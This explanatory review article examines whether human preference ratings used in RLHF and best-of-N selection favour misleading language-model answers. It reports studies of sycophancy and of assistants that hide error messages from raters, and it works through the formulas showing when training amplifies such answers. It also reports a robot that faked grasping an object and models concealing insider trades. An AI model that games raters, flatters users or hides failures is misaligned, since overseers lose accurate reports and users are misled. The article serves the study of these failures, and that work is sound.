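# Do human preference judgements select for deceptive answers from language models, and does the effect grow with capability?

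## How people score language models, and what counts as deception

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, produce text by repeatedly picking a likely next word or piece of a word. A model trained only to do this imitates the writing in its training data, which is often a poor way to answer a question. Developers therefore ask people which answers are good and adjust their models towards the answers people prefer. Companies and researchers also use such judgements to rank finished models. Both methods work only as well as people can recognise a good answer. When a wrong answer looks right, people may prefer it to an honest one, and a process that relies on those judgements may then produce more answers like it. The evidence is mixed on whether this happens in practice and whether it gets worse as models become more capable.

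### Where human judgement enters

A rater is anyone who scores or compares a model's answers, such as a paid annotator, a study participant or an ordinary user. Sometimes the rater gives an absolute rating, such as a mark out of seven or a verdict that an answer is right. More often the rater picks the better of two answers to the same prompt. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, chose comparisons because people found it much easier to compare consistently than to score consistently. Their research at OpenAI and DeepMind set the pattern for much later work, although it dealt with video games and simulated robots rather than text. Contractors watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and typically spent three to five seconds on a pair. They could also call the clips equal or say that they could not compare them.

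Public leaderboards also rely on comparisons. On ChatbotArena, users enter their own prompts and vote for the better of two models' outputs. The site ranks models by these votes, and Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used them as training data for one experiment in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. Chat products also collect ratings through thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, point out that ChatGPT users press these buttons without having seen the web pages the model consulted, and that OpenAI's privacy policy allowed the company to train on the feedback.

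A contractor who has passed a screening test presumably checks more than someone voting out of curiosity. But all these channels produce preference judgements, which reflect how an answer looked to one person in the time they spent on it.

### From comparisons to a trained model

Preference training means adjusting a model so that its answers score well with raters, or with an automatic stand-in for them. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used RLHF to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The team hired 40 contractors, who began by writing good answers to prompts. Before the preference steps, the team trained GPT-3 to imitate these demonstrations, using about 13,000 prompts.

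The team first collected comparisons. The model produced several answers to one prompt and a contractor ranked them; this dataset covered 33,000 prompts.

Next they fitted a reward model, a second network that reads a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, *r*. Training pushes that number up for answers that contractors preferred and down for the ones they passed over. Christiano and colleagues had used a standard statistical rule for this, the Bradley-Terry model of 1952:

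P(rater prefers A to B) = exp(*r*(A)) / (exp(*r*(A)) + exp(*r*(B)))

If the two answers have equal scores, the formula gives each a 50% chance of winning. A one-point lead gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance, and a two-point lead gives it 88%. These chances depend only on the difference between the scores, so adding the same amount to every score leaves them unchanged. The fitting procedure finds the scores that make the recorded choices most probable.

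Christiano and colleagues also assumed that raters answer at random 10% of the time. This accounts for careless errors, which tend to cancel out over many comparisons, but not for mistakes that most raters share. If people generally mistake a confident tone for knowledge, a reward model that gives confident answers higher scores is accurately predicting the raters' choices.

The last step is to optimise the language model against the reward model. The language model answers new prompts (31,000 in InstructGPT's case), the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the language model towards answers that score well. No person reads the answers at this stage. Developers usually add a penalty for moving far from the starting model. They can also gather new comparisons on the improved model and repeat the process. A newer method, direct preference optimisation,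 skips the separate reward model and trains the language model directly on the comparisons. Lang and colleagues argue that it has the same problem when the comparisons are based on an incomplete view.

A simpler way to use a score is best-of-N. The developer draws N answers from an unchanged model, scores each one and keeps the highest. With N = 16, the user sees the answer that looked best and none of the other fifteen. The selected answers can also be used for training. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022) sampled N revisions of an answer, kept the highest-scoring one and then trained a model on the revisions selected this way.

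Preference training has done well on the measures its developers chose. Contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that test whether a model repeats false claims, InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, it made things up 21% of the time, against 41% for GPT-3. InstructGPT was also trained on demonstrations, so these comparisons do not isolate the effect of the raters' choices. They still count against the view that training on human approval must work against truth.

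Ouyang and colleagues fitted the model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their contractors and the researchers themselves. They do not claim to have captured human values in general.

### Three scores for one answer

Wen and colleagues distinguish three quantities that people often conflate when they call an answer "good". True quality is what the developer wants, such as a program that works or a correct reading of a document. Establishing it can take experts with no time limit, which is too expensive for large-scale training. The human score is the rating given by human raters, who are typically individuals working with limited time. The proxy score comes from the reward model or another automatic stand-in, and is the only one of the three that training optimises.

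A system can score well on the proxy with output that raters would judge to be bad. Wen and colleagues cite a summary-writing system rewarded for its score on ROUGE, an automatic measure of overlap with a reference text. It scored highly with barely readable summaries. They also cite a boat in a video game that went round in circles, hitting the same target for points. Anyone who looks at either result can see the failure.

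*Learning from human preferences* (2017), the OpenAI post that announced the work of Christiano and colleagues, describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object while evaluators watched from a fixed camera angle. The robot placed its hand between the camera and the object, so it appeared to be grasping it. The true quality was zero, but the human score was high, and so was the proxy score, which the system had learned from the evaluators. The researchers dealt with the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene so that evaluators could judge depth.

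Wen and colleagues argue that an answer which fools only the proxy does less harm than one which fools people, because people can reject an output they recognise as bad. They also argue that answers which fool people are harder to arrive at, because the training process has direct access to the proxy score but not to the human score. A trick that works on the proxy has to work on people too, which is most likely when the reward model has picked up a weakness that the raters share.

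This reasoning assumes that a person reads the answers. When answers go straight into other software, a failure that any reader would notice may go undetected. Developers also increasingly use automatic checks instead of human judgement.

### Errors, misleading answers and deception

In *From Hallucination to Scheming*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give the hypothetical example of a model that falsely tells a user, "This supplement has strong clinical evidence for treating anxiety." The user would read the same words in each of three cases. The model may have lacked the information and produced a plausible sentence. It may have had access to the mixed evidence but agreed with what the user seemed to believe, because preference training had rewarded agreement. Or it may have had an objective, such as keeping the user engaged, that the false belief would serve.

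A false sentence is an error even if the reader is a pharmacist who recognises the mistake and so isn't misled. A misleading answer leaves the rater with a false belief, either about the facts or about how good the answer is, whatever the model represents internally. It can do this without containing any false statements. Shi and colleagues distinguish fabrication from omission (leaving out a caveat that matters) and from what they call pragmatic distortion, where true statements mislead through framing or emphasis. They surveyed 50 benchmarks (standard test sets) and found that all 50 tested fabrication, nine tested omission and only three touched on distortion. Research that counts false statements will therefore miss an unknown number of misleading answers.

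Sycophancy, which means endorsing the user's view or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy, can mislead in any of these ways. Shi and colleagues think most sycophancy is plausibly a by-product of training, but add that a model that chose to agree in order to win good ratings would look the same from outside.

Some writers prefer to speak of indifference to truth rather than deception. The idea goes back to the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who distinguished liars, who must keep track of the truth to hide it, from bullshitters, who don't care whether what they say is true. *The Polite Liar* (DeVilling, 2025) applies this distinction to RLHF. A user asks when a package will arrive, and a model with no access to shipping records replies that it should take three to five business days. DeVilling calls this structural indifference rather than deception, because the reward measures satisfaction,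 while truth "carries no gradient", meaning that nothing in training pushes towards it. This argument is philosophical rather than empirical, and it seems too strong as a general claim, since training does push towards truth, if only indirectly, when raters notice falsehoods and mark them down. The description fits best when raters cannot tell whether an answer is true.

The main disagreement about what counts as deception is over intent. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *AI Deception*, offer a functional definition drawn from the study of animal signals. Roughly, a signal is deceptive if it gives the receiver a mistaken belief, the receiver acts reasonably on that belief, and the action benefits the sender. This definition doesn't require proof of what the sender intended. To exclude accidents, they ask whether the signal becomes more likely as it becomes more useful to the sender, whether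 it recurs in similar situations, and whether it changes what the receiver does. A habit of bluffing reinforced by preference training could well meet all these conditions.

*Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (Wu et al., 2025) defines deception more narrowly, as a deliberate attempt to create or maintain a belief that the model itself considers false. Similarly, deception in the strict sense requires that the model represents the truth and gives a misleading answer because that answer will produce a false belief. Much of the disagreement over whether training "teaches models to deceive" arises because people don't say whether they are using the wide definition or the strict one.

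### Why a false output is not enough

*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, preprint, September 2026) begins with a system controlled by two coin flips. The first decides whether it announces that it will or will not trade on insider information, and the second decides whether it admits this to the user. A quarter of the time, the system trades and conceals the fact. Anyone judging by the transcript alone would call it deceitful, but the second flip is independent of the first, and nothing in the mechanism responds to what the user will believe. Biasing the coins would make this combination more frequent without making the system more deceitful.

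A language model scores the possible continuations of a text, and a sampling rule then picks one, often with some randomness. Shkolnikov showed two freely downloadable models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, an equipment log and asked a yes-or-no question about it. Some of the sampled answers were false even though the model had scored the true answer higher. The sampling rule could pick the false answer in 123 of 480 cases for Gemma and 31 of 480 for Qwen, and in those cases about one response in five was false.

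Asking a model afterwards does not settle what it "knew" at the time. Shkolnikov told models to choose secretly among ten options and reply only "DONE". When asked later which option they had chosen, they gave answers spread across all ten. They had not made a choice, because every run had reached the same state through the same text. When the prompt had fixed a secret choice beforehand, the models gave that choice about 99.9% of the probability. This result is directly relevant to the method of Wu and colleagues, who compare a model's answer with its later answer to an easier question and treat the later one as a guide to what the model believed. The easier question changes the input, and Shkolnikov objects that the later answer shows only what the model favours at that point.

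Even so, a model that scores the false answer higher may simply be wrong. Evidence of deception in the strict sense has to show that the prospect of misleading somebody affects the model's preference. Shkolnikov tested this with a fictional trading firm in which the model, playing a trading system, reports to a manager. In one version the manager already knows about the insider tip, and in the other she does not. Both models leaned further towards concealment when she did not know, by 33 percentage points for Gemma and 13 for Qwen. This is evidence that the recipient's knowledge matters, but it is fragile, because the effects fell to 8 points and 1 point when the question was worded negatively.

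A further experiment examined where the strategy comes from. Telling the models to hide the source of the trade raised concealment by 48 points for Gemma and 24 for Qwen, compared with giving them only a motive to hide it. Any concealment without instructions could still have come from patterns in the training data. This bears on whether the objective is the model's own, which is a stronger claim than strict deception requires.

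Shkolnikov wrote the preprint alone, studied two mid-sized models, and labels several of the comparisons exploratory. The numbers may well not carry over to larger systems, but the point about the coins does not depend on them.

### Selection without intent

Lang and colleagues describe an assistant that installs software and can run commands in a way that discards error messages. The rater sees only the log. When an installation fails, a trusting rater prefers a log that hides the error to one that shows it, because the log looks clean. Training on such verdicts makes hiding errors more common. The model doesn't have to want to conceal anything for this to happen, just as the robot hand needed no theory of what its evaluators believed. Lang and colleagues call the result deceptive inflation and define it without reference to intent. It occurs when, compared with a reference model, raters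 overestimate the model's results by more on average and the model earns more approval.

The same pressure might eventually produce a model that does represent its raters' beliefs and exploits them. That would be deception in the strict sense, and showing it would take the kind of evidence that Shkolnikov asks for. But misleading answers can become more common without strict deception, and users who rely on those answers are no better off when the model isn't deceptive in this sense.

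Whether human judgements select for deceptive answers is therefore first a question about misleading answers, and it has two parts. The first is whether raters favour misleading answers. The natural measure is the reward gap, the average score of misleading answers minus the average score of honest answers to the same prompts. A related measure is the false-positive rate, the share of wrong answers that raters accept as right, but a high rate does not prove that raters prefer wrong answers. Raters who accept 60% of wrong answers and 90% of right ones are easy to fool, but selecting the answers they accept would still favour right answers.

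The effect could grow or shrink as models become more capable. A more capable model makes fewer mistakes, which leaves fewer wrong answers for raters to favour. But its remaining mistakes may be harder to spot, and it may defend them better. Capable models might also help raters check answers. The effects of capability are easy to confuse with those of preference training, which led raters to prefer the small InstructGPT model to one more than a hundred times its size. If a large model with a lot of preference training misleads people more often than a small model with little, either size or training could be responsible.

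## When choosing the preferred answer makes misleading answers more common

Raters may prefer misleading answers on some prompts, but this changes what users see only when a developer uses the raters' verdicts to select answers or train a model. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows when such selection or training makes an unwanted trait more common. The paper studies sycophancy, narrowly defined as endorsing a user's false belief, but most of its mathematics applies to any trait that an answer either has or lacks, including being misleading.

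### How training reweights the answers

Developers usually penalise a model for moving far from its starting point, which Shapira and colleagues call the base policy. (A policy is a rule that gives each possible answer a probability.) On their account, training maximises

average reward − (1/β) × distance from the base policy

The distance is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. β (beta) represents the optimisation pressure. A larger β reduces the penalty for moving away from the base policy, so training favours high rewards more strongly.

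If training could set the probability of every answer freely, the best solution would be

new probability = old probability × exp(β × reward) / Z

Here Z is the average of exp(β × reward) over the base policy's answers, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to one. Under this formula, training only makes some of the answers the model could already give more likely and others less likely. If one answer's reward is one point higher than another's, training multiplies its odds relative to the other by 2.7 at β = 1 and by 148 at β = 5.

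To find out what happens to misleading answers, let *g* be 1 for a misleading answer and 0 for an honest one, so that the average of *g* is the share of misleading answers. Under the new policy, this share equals the base policy's average of *g* × exp(β × reward), divided by Z. Subtracting the old share gives

change in share = Cov(*g*, exp(β × reward)) / Z

Cov is the covariance over the base policy's answers, the average of the product minus the product of the averages. It is positive when misleading answers have a larger exponential weight on average than honest ones. Z is always positive, so at any pressure the sign of the covariance determines whether training makes misleading answers more or less common.

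The covariance can be broken down further. Let *p* be the share of misleading answers before training, M the average of exp(β × reward) among misleading answers, and H the same average among honest ones. Then

change in share = *p*(1 − *p*) × (M − H) / Z

The factor *p*(1 − *p*) is largest, at 0.25, when the base policy misleads half the time. It is about 0.02 when *p* is 2%, and when *p* is zero the base policy produces no misleading answers to amplify. Shapira and colleagues conclude that a model is largely protected if it stays confident of the facts whatever the user suggests.

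When β is small, exp(β × reward) is close to 1 + β × reward, and the formula simplifies:

change in share ≈ β × *p*(1 − *p*) × reward gap

Under weak pressure, the direction depends only on the reward gap. Under stronger pressure, the average reward predicts the direction poorly, because the exponential gives most of the weight to the highest-scoring answers. Suppose every misleading answer scores 1, while honest answers score 5 one time in ten and 0 otherwise. Misleading answers score higher on average, 1 to 0.5, so very light pressure makes them more common. By β = 1, the few high-scoring honest answers outweigh that difference (M is 2.7 and H is 15.7), and training makes honest answers more common. Shapira and colleagues give a counterexample of this form. The reverse can happen when a few misleading answers score far above everything else.

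### From raters' choices to a reward gap

The Bradley-Terry formula also works in reverse, giving an answer's lead in score from its chance of winning:

*r*(A) − *r*(B) = ln(P(rater prefers A) / P(rater prefers B))

The right-hand side is the log-odds of A winning. If A wins 60% of its comparisons against another answer, its odds are 1.5 and its lead is 0.41 points.

The reward gap depends on how raters judge mixed pairs, in which one answer is misleading and the other honest. Shapira and colleagues measure rater bias as the average log-odds that raters prefer the misleading answer in such a pair. If the Bradley-Terry model can reproduce the raters' choices exactly, and there are enough comparisons, the reward gap equals this bias.

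Misleading answers can win more than half of their comparisons with honest answers even when their average log-odds of winning are negative. Suppose nine in ten misleading answers are subtle and each beats an honest answer 60% of the time, while the tenth contains a blunder and wins 1% of the time. Misleading answers then win 54% of mixed pairs, but their average log-odds are slightly negative (−0.09) because the blunder loses so heavily. Shapira and colleagues prove that such cases exist no matter how often the unwanted answers win.

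This offers little protection. With the same invented numbers, M is already above H at β = 1, and a 20% starting share of misleading answers rises to about 25%. Training almost eliminates the blunders but makes the subtle answers more common. A developer who looked only at average scores would have expected an improvement.

Raters' choices may also not fit the Bradley-Terry model, for instance if raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. In that case, a positive bias guarantees a positive gap only if it is large enough. If every mixed pair has a win probability between δ and 1 − δ, and the reward model's predictions stay in that range and are wrong by ε on average, the bias must exceed ε / (δ(1 − δ)). With δ = 10% and an average error of two percentage points, the threshold is 0.22, equivalent to winning about 56% of comparisons. Below the threshold, the gap can be negative. In the paper's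 four-answer example, where the threshold is higher, the bias is 0.32 and the gap is −0.07.

Other researchers have measured raters' biases directly. Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why raters might prefer agreement to accuracy. A supportive answer may seem kinder, even to a rater who does not share the user's belief, or the rater may hold the same mistaken belief. If the second reason matters much, the bias should be stronger when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, as happens with thumbs-up buttons and public voting sites. They offer this as a conjecture and did not test it. A label records which answer won but not why, so training can also amplify an unwanted trait that raters do not favour, if that trait accompanies quality. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) found this in *Alignment Tampering*, using models they had built to show the effect.

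### A worked example

Suppose a rater compares an honest answer with a misleading one. With probability *q*, the rater notices the flaw and picks the honest answer. Otherwise, the rater goes by appearances and picks the misleading answer with probability *s*. The misleading answer wins with probability (1 − *q*)*s*, and choosing the preferred answer makes misleading answers more common only if this probability is above one half.

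If *s* is 0.8, a rater who misses the flaw prefers the misleading answer 80% of the time. If raters notice a quarter of the flaws (*q* = 0.25), the misleading answer wins 60% of comparisons and leads by 0.41 points. At β = 5, training then multiplies the odds of a misleading answer by 1.5⁵, or about 7.6, so a model that misled 20% of the time before training does so about 65% of the time afterward. If raters notice half of the flaws instead, the misleading answer wins 40% of comparisons, and the same training lowers the rate from 20% to about 3%.

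| Misleading share before training | *q* | Misleading answer wins | Share after, β = 1 | Share after, β = 5 | Share after, β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.25 | 60% | 27% | 65% | 94% |
| 20% | 0.5 | 40% | 14% | 3% | 0.4% |
| 2% | 0.25 | 60% | 3% | 13% | 54% |

The tipping point for *s* = 0.8 is *q* = 0.375, where each answer wins half the time and training changes nothing. When the pressure is strong, small differences in *q* on either side of this point have large effects.

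If raters miss three-quarters of the flaws and have no preference between the two answers when they miss one (*s* = 0.5), they choose the misleading answer only 37.5% of the time, so training on their choices still favours honesty. Training favours the misleading answer only if raters who miss its flaw prefer it to the honest one.

A low starting rate helps, but misleading answers can still become common. At β = 5, the model that began at 2% misleads about 13% of the time, more than six times its starting rate, while the model that began at 20% reaches 65%, roughly three times its starting rate. At β = 10, the model that began at 2% misleads more than half the time.

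The example also shows how capability can have opposing effects. Suppose a weak model misleads 20% of the time before training and raters notice half of its flaws. A stronger model misleads only 2% of the time, but raters notice only a quarter of its flaws because they are subtler. After training at β = 5, the stronger model misleads about 13% of the time and the weaker one about 3%. If raters noticed half of the stronger model's flaws too, its rate would fall to about 0.3%. The effect of capability therefore depends heavily on whether raters' ability to spot flaws keeps up with the models.

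### Selecting the best of N answers

Best-of-N has its own version of the covariance result. Take one answer and let U be the share of the base policy's answers that score no higher. The answer wins if none of the other N − 1 draws beats it, which has probability U to the power N − 1. Any of the N draws could be the winner, so selection multiplies the answer's original probability by N × U^(N−1). The change in the share of misleading answers is

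change in share = N × Cov(*g*, U^(N−1))

With N = 16, the best answer becomes 16 times as likely as before, and an answer at the 90th percentile about 3.3 times as likely. A middling answer is almost never chosen. Unlike the formula for training, this one describes the actual procedure exactly, provided no two draws tie for the top score.

Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, so a lead of a hundredth of a point has the same effect as a larger one. In the worked example with *q* = 0.25, every misleading answer scores slightly more than every honest one, so the procedure returns a misleading answer whenever the draws include at least one. If 20% of answers are misleading to begin with, this happens 59% of the time with four draws and 97% of the time with sixteen. If every honest answer scored higher instead, the procedure would return a misleading answer only when all the draws were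 misleading, which happens less than once in 600 tries with four draws. In practice the scores of honest and misleading answers overlap, so the results are less extreme.

### How often reward models favour agreement

Shapira and colleagues also measured reward gaps in existing reward models. They used prompts from a sycophancy test built on factual question sets, including TruthfulQA. In some prompts, the user suggests an answer. For example, the user asks whether muscle turns into fat without exercise and adds, "I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure". In other prompts, the user challenges the model's first answer and asks whether it is sure.

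For each prompt, the researchers generated 128 responses, telling the model to support the user's view in half of them and to put accuracy first in the other half. They then scored the responses with three public reward models trained on human comparisons. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, responses that agreed with the user scored higher on average than responses that corrected the user. This happened slightly more often when the user challenged an earlier answer than when the user made a suggestion. The reward models ranged from about 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters and gave similar results, so within this range a larger reward model did not solve the problem.

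So on most of the prompts, the reward models had learned to prefer correction to agreement, even though the user was hinting at a different answer. The percentages do not show whether the overall effect is good or bad, because that also depends on the size of the gaps and on how often the model agrees with the user in the first place.

The team next tested whether these gaps predict how selection changes sycophancy. They divided the prompts by the sign of the gap and ran best-of-N on each group, using a different model from the one that had produced the 128 responses. As N grew, the selected answers became more sycophantic on prompts where the gap favoured agreement and less sycophantic where it favoured correction. The theory roughly requires this result, since the same reward model supplied both the gaps and the selection scores. But the experiment also showed that gaps measured on one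 model's staged responses predicted the direction of the change in another model's ordinary responses.

The team also compared a publicly available model before and after reinforcement learning, and found it more sycophantic afterwards across the full set of prompts. Because they used existing versions of the model, this comparison tests the measured gaps less directly than best-of-N does.

The 30–40% figure has several limitations. The two sets of responses came from different instructions, so they may have differed in style as well as substance. A response written to support the user may sound warmer or more assured, and Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that they did not control for length or strength of sentiment. Agreement is also not a factual error in one of their prompt templates, where the user suggests the correct answer, or in one of their printed examples, which asks for the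 assistant's favourite colour. The reward models are small public ones and may not resemble those that large companies use.

### Raters who see only part of what happened

Shapira and colleagues assume that raters are biased towards agreement. Lang and colleagues show that even raters who lack this bias and reason sensibly can steer training in the wrong direction, because they see only part of what happened.

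In their model, the rater reads a log of the system's work, assigns a probability to each sequence of events that could have produced it, and values the log at the probability-weighted average of what those sequences would be worth. These averages replace the scores in the Bradley-Terry model. Standard RLHF treats the resulting choices as though the rater had seen everything. With unlimited comparisons, it produces the system whose work looks best to the rater, even if another system's work is better.

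The difference between the two comes from the rater's errors. Averaged over everything a system does,

apparent value = true value + overestimation − underestimation

When the system that looks best to a rater is not the one that is best, it has a higher apparent value and a lower true value than the best system, so the rater must overestimate it more, underestimate it less, or both. Greater overestimation is deceptive inflation, and lower underestimation is what Lang and colleagues call overjustification, in which the system gives the rater a more accurate picture of its work but does the work less well. They compare it to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving how much she did last week and leaves no time to plan the next week. By their theorem, at least one of the two failures must occur in these cases, provided that the same events always produce the same log.

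In one of their examples, the assistant that hides error messages has to install the drivers for a graphics card and then CUDA, which lets programs use the card for general computing. Installing only the drivers is worth 1 point, and installing both is worth 11. If the CUDA installation fails, the total is −4. If the assistant also hides the failure, the total is −5, because the user dislikes not being told about it.

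Suppose that CUDA installs successfully half the time, and that a success earns 11 points, a visible failure −4 and a hidden failure −5. An assistant that reports errors earns 3.5 points on average, and one that hides them earns 3. But a hidden failure leaves a log that mentions only the drivers, and the assistant would have left the same log if it had never tried to install CUDA, which earns 1 point. If the rater thinks the two explanations equally likely, they would value the log at −2, the average of 1 and −5, which is better than the −4 of a visible failure. Hiding errors therefore appears to earn 4.5 points on average, so training favours it.

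With these payoffs, training favours open reporting only if the rater is more than 83% sure that such a log conceals a failure. If the penalty for hiding a failure is *c* points instead of 1, the threshold is 5 / (5 + *c*), so raters who mind concealment more don't need to be as suspicious. In simulations, the learned behaviour switched exactly at the predicted threshold.

A rater's suspicion can also make training favour the wrong behaviour. Suppose that CUDA has only a 10% chance of installing and the rater is 90% sure that a log mentioning only the drivers conceals a failure. The best choice is to install only the drivers, which earns 1 point. But the rater values the resulting log at −4.4, while a visible attempt to install CUDA is worth −2.5 on average. Training therefore favours the attempt, even though it will probably fail, because the rater can see it. This problem is called overjustification,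 and it does not involve misleading the rater.

### What modelling the rater's view can repair

Misleading answers become more common partly because the training procedure ignores the rater's limited view. Lang and colleagues worked out what the procedure could learn if it were given an exact model of what the rater sees and believes. They tested this corrected procedure in four simulated cases, with a synthetic rater whose beliefs they had specified. Standard RLHF did not find the best behaviour in any of them. The corrected procedure found it in three, although they attribute one of these to luck.

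It failed in the case described above, where CUDA installs half the time and the rater is 50% suspicious. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed error messages, so the rater's choices show only the average value of the two kinds of success. They fit equally well with a reward function that greatly overvalues success with suppression and undervalues success without it by enough to keep the average the same. A system trained on that function would hide errors. More comparisons of the same kind would not help, because a rater with either set of values would make the same choices.

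In other situations the feedback does determine the values, apart from a constant that doesn't affect behaviour. Lang and colleagues prove that when the correction is applied in these situations, small mistakes about what the rater believes cause only small mistakes in the inferred values.

This correction would still be hard to use in practice. Raters differ in what they believe, and nobody forms a belief about every detail of a complex computer system. An incomplete correction can be worse than standard RLHF, because some reward functions that fit the feedback perfectly lead to worse behaviour. Lang and colleagues suggest combining many cheap judgements from a partial view with a few expensive ones from a full view. Raters could also question the system about what it did, but this only helps if they can tell whether its replies reflect what it represents internally.

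### Assumptions, and cases where selection favours honesty

Both analyses assume unlimited comparisons and training that finds the exact optimum. Shapira and colleagues also assume that the model can adjust its answers to each prompt independently. A real reward model has to generalise from a limited set of prompts. If raters reward confident guesses on questions they can't check, the reward model may also favour such guesses on questions they can. But it could also learn to penalise false answers on easy questions and then do the same on hard ones. The theory does not show which is more likely, and Shapira and colleagues accept that imperfect training could alter the effects they predict.

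The raters in these models also never learn. In the worked example, *q* stays the same however often misleading answers appear, and the rater in the CUDA example is no more suspicious after seeing a hundred clean logs. In practice, raters may learn to recognise misleading answers if developers collect new comparisons on the trained model. Lang and colleagues show that, in the extreme case, a rater who knows exactly how the system behaves and reasons perfectly will judge it correctly on average, even without seeing anything it did. They call this case unrealistic, but it suggests that experienced raters should be harder to exploit than new ones, as long as the misleading answers don't change faster than the raters learn.

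The argument from rater bias does not apply when the reward comes from running tests on a program or from a proof checker. Shapira and colleagues note that if misleading answers score higher under such a system, the fault is in how the check was specified.

When people do supply the reward, selection favours honesty if raters notice flaws often enough, or if those who miss them find honest answers at least as attractive. The second condition probably depends on whether the model knows the right answer. If it does, it can state that answer as clearly and confidently as a false one. Otherwise, the honest answer is to admit uncertainty, and raters who cannot check a confident guess may well find the guess more useful. A model that learns more facts can therefore become more honest under the same raters, because it less often has to choose between guessing and admitting uncertainty.

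## What raters reward when accuracy is hard to see

The result in the worked example depended on how often raters notice a flaw and which answer they prefer when they miss it. Studies have usually measured only one of these. Some asked people to find errors, while others recorded which answer people preferred, often without establishing whether it was false. None of them trained a model on the judgements they collected, so their results show what raters reward but not how training on those judgements would affect a model.

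### An assertive tone

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, recruited native English speakers through Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research. One group rated news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most of them written by language models, from 1 to 5 by whatever standards they liked. A separate group checked the same texts for ten kinds of error. The researchers paid 30 pence for rating a pair of texts and 60 pence for checking a pair. Median pay was more than £13 an hour, so participants typically spent less than a minute and a half rating a pair and less than three minutes checking one.

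Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall mark the most. Factual errors and misreadings of the source lowered it much less. This may be partly because crowdworkers also reported the errors, so an error nobody noticed could not count against a text.

The researchers then varied the tone. They gave the models a hidden instruction to sound either cautious and uncertain or authoritative and persuasive, and later checked a sample of the answers themselves. Leaving out refusals, the two groups reported factual errors at these rates:

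| Hidden instruction | Crowdworkers reported a factual error | Researchers reported a factual error |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The assertive answers contained the most errors, but the crowdworkers reported the fewest errors in them. Even if every reported error was real, these rates imply that the crowdworkers missed at least 43% of the errors in cautious answers, 79% in ordinary ones and 91% in assertive ones. They were instructed to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, but presumably few did so thoroughly in the time they spent.

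The exact percentages are uncertain because the researchers checked 300 answers, roughly 60 in each of five styles, and knew what they were testing. Cautious answers also tended to be shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be wrong. But the gap between the two groups is large, and it widens with assertiveness.

Perceived assertiveness also correlated with raters' overall quality scores, at 0.68, although Hosking and colleagues point out that people may perceive an answer as assertive because it is good. Complex language correlated with quality scores too, at 0.53, but had little effect on how many factual errors the crowdworkers reported.

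A general impression of an answer can affect judgements about its facts. As an attention check, the researchers sometimes showed an answer beside the wrong prompt. This made the answer irrelevant but no less true, yet crowdworkers reported more factual errors in it. Checking for errors can also affect the overall judgement. People who had gone through the list of errors gave overall marks that tracked those errors more closely than other people's marks did. What a developer asks raters to look for therefore affects what they reward.

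This experiment shows that raters miss more errors when the tone is confident. Raters did not compare a confident false answer with a cautious true one, so the experiment does not measure how often they would prefer the false answer.

### Agreement in existing preference data

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) helped make sycophancy a prominent concern with *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They tested five assistants of the time and found that all of them often gave way to their users. When a user asked Claude 1.3 whether it was sure of an answer, it wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

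To find out whether raters had encouraged this, the team analysed 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset in which crowdworkers chose the more helpful of two answers. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, including how well written and truthful they were and how closely they matched the user's views. The team then used a regression to estimate how much each feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen when the others stayed the same.

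Raters were more likely to prefer an answer if it matched the user's views, and also if it was truthful. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points. Agreement with the user was consistently among the strongest predictors, though an authoritative tone was stronger in some versions of the analysis. GPT-4 judged which answer was more truthful, so the analysis would have missed any falsehood that GPT-4 failed to detect.

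Agreement is a fault only when the user is wrong, and this analysis did not separate those cases from the rest. A later study by a team at Meta, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), did. It examined three collections of human choices: HH-RLHF, votes on Chatbot Arena, and Community Alignment, whose annotators in five countries each chose among four answers. A language model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, rated every answer on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation and judged whether the user's claim was valid. In tests, the grading method matched human labels about 92% of the time.

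The margin in the last two columns of the table is how often the preferred answer was the more agreeable one minus how often it was the less agreeable one.

| Dataset | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Margin, valid factual claims | Margin, invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +14.2 | +23.4 |
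| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +4.1 | −2.3 |

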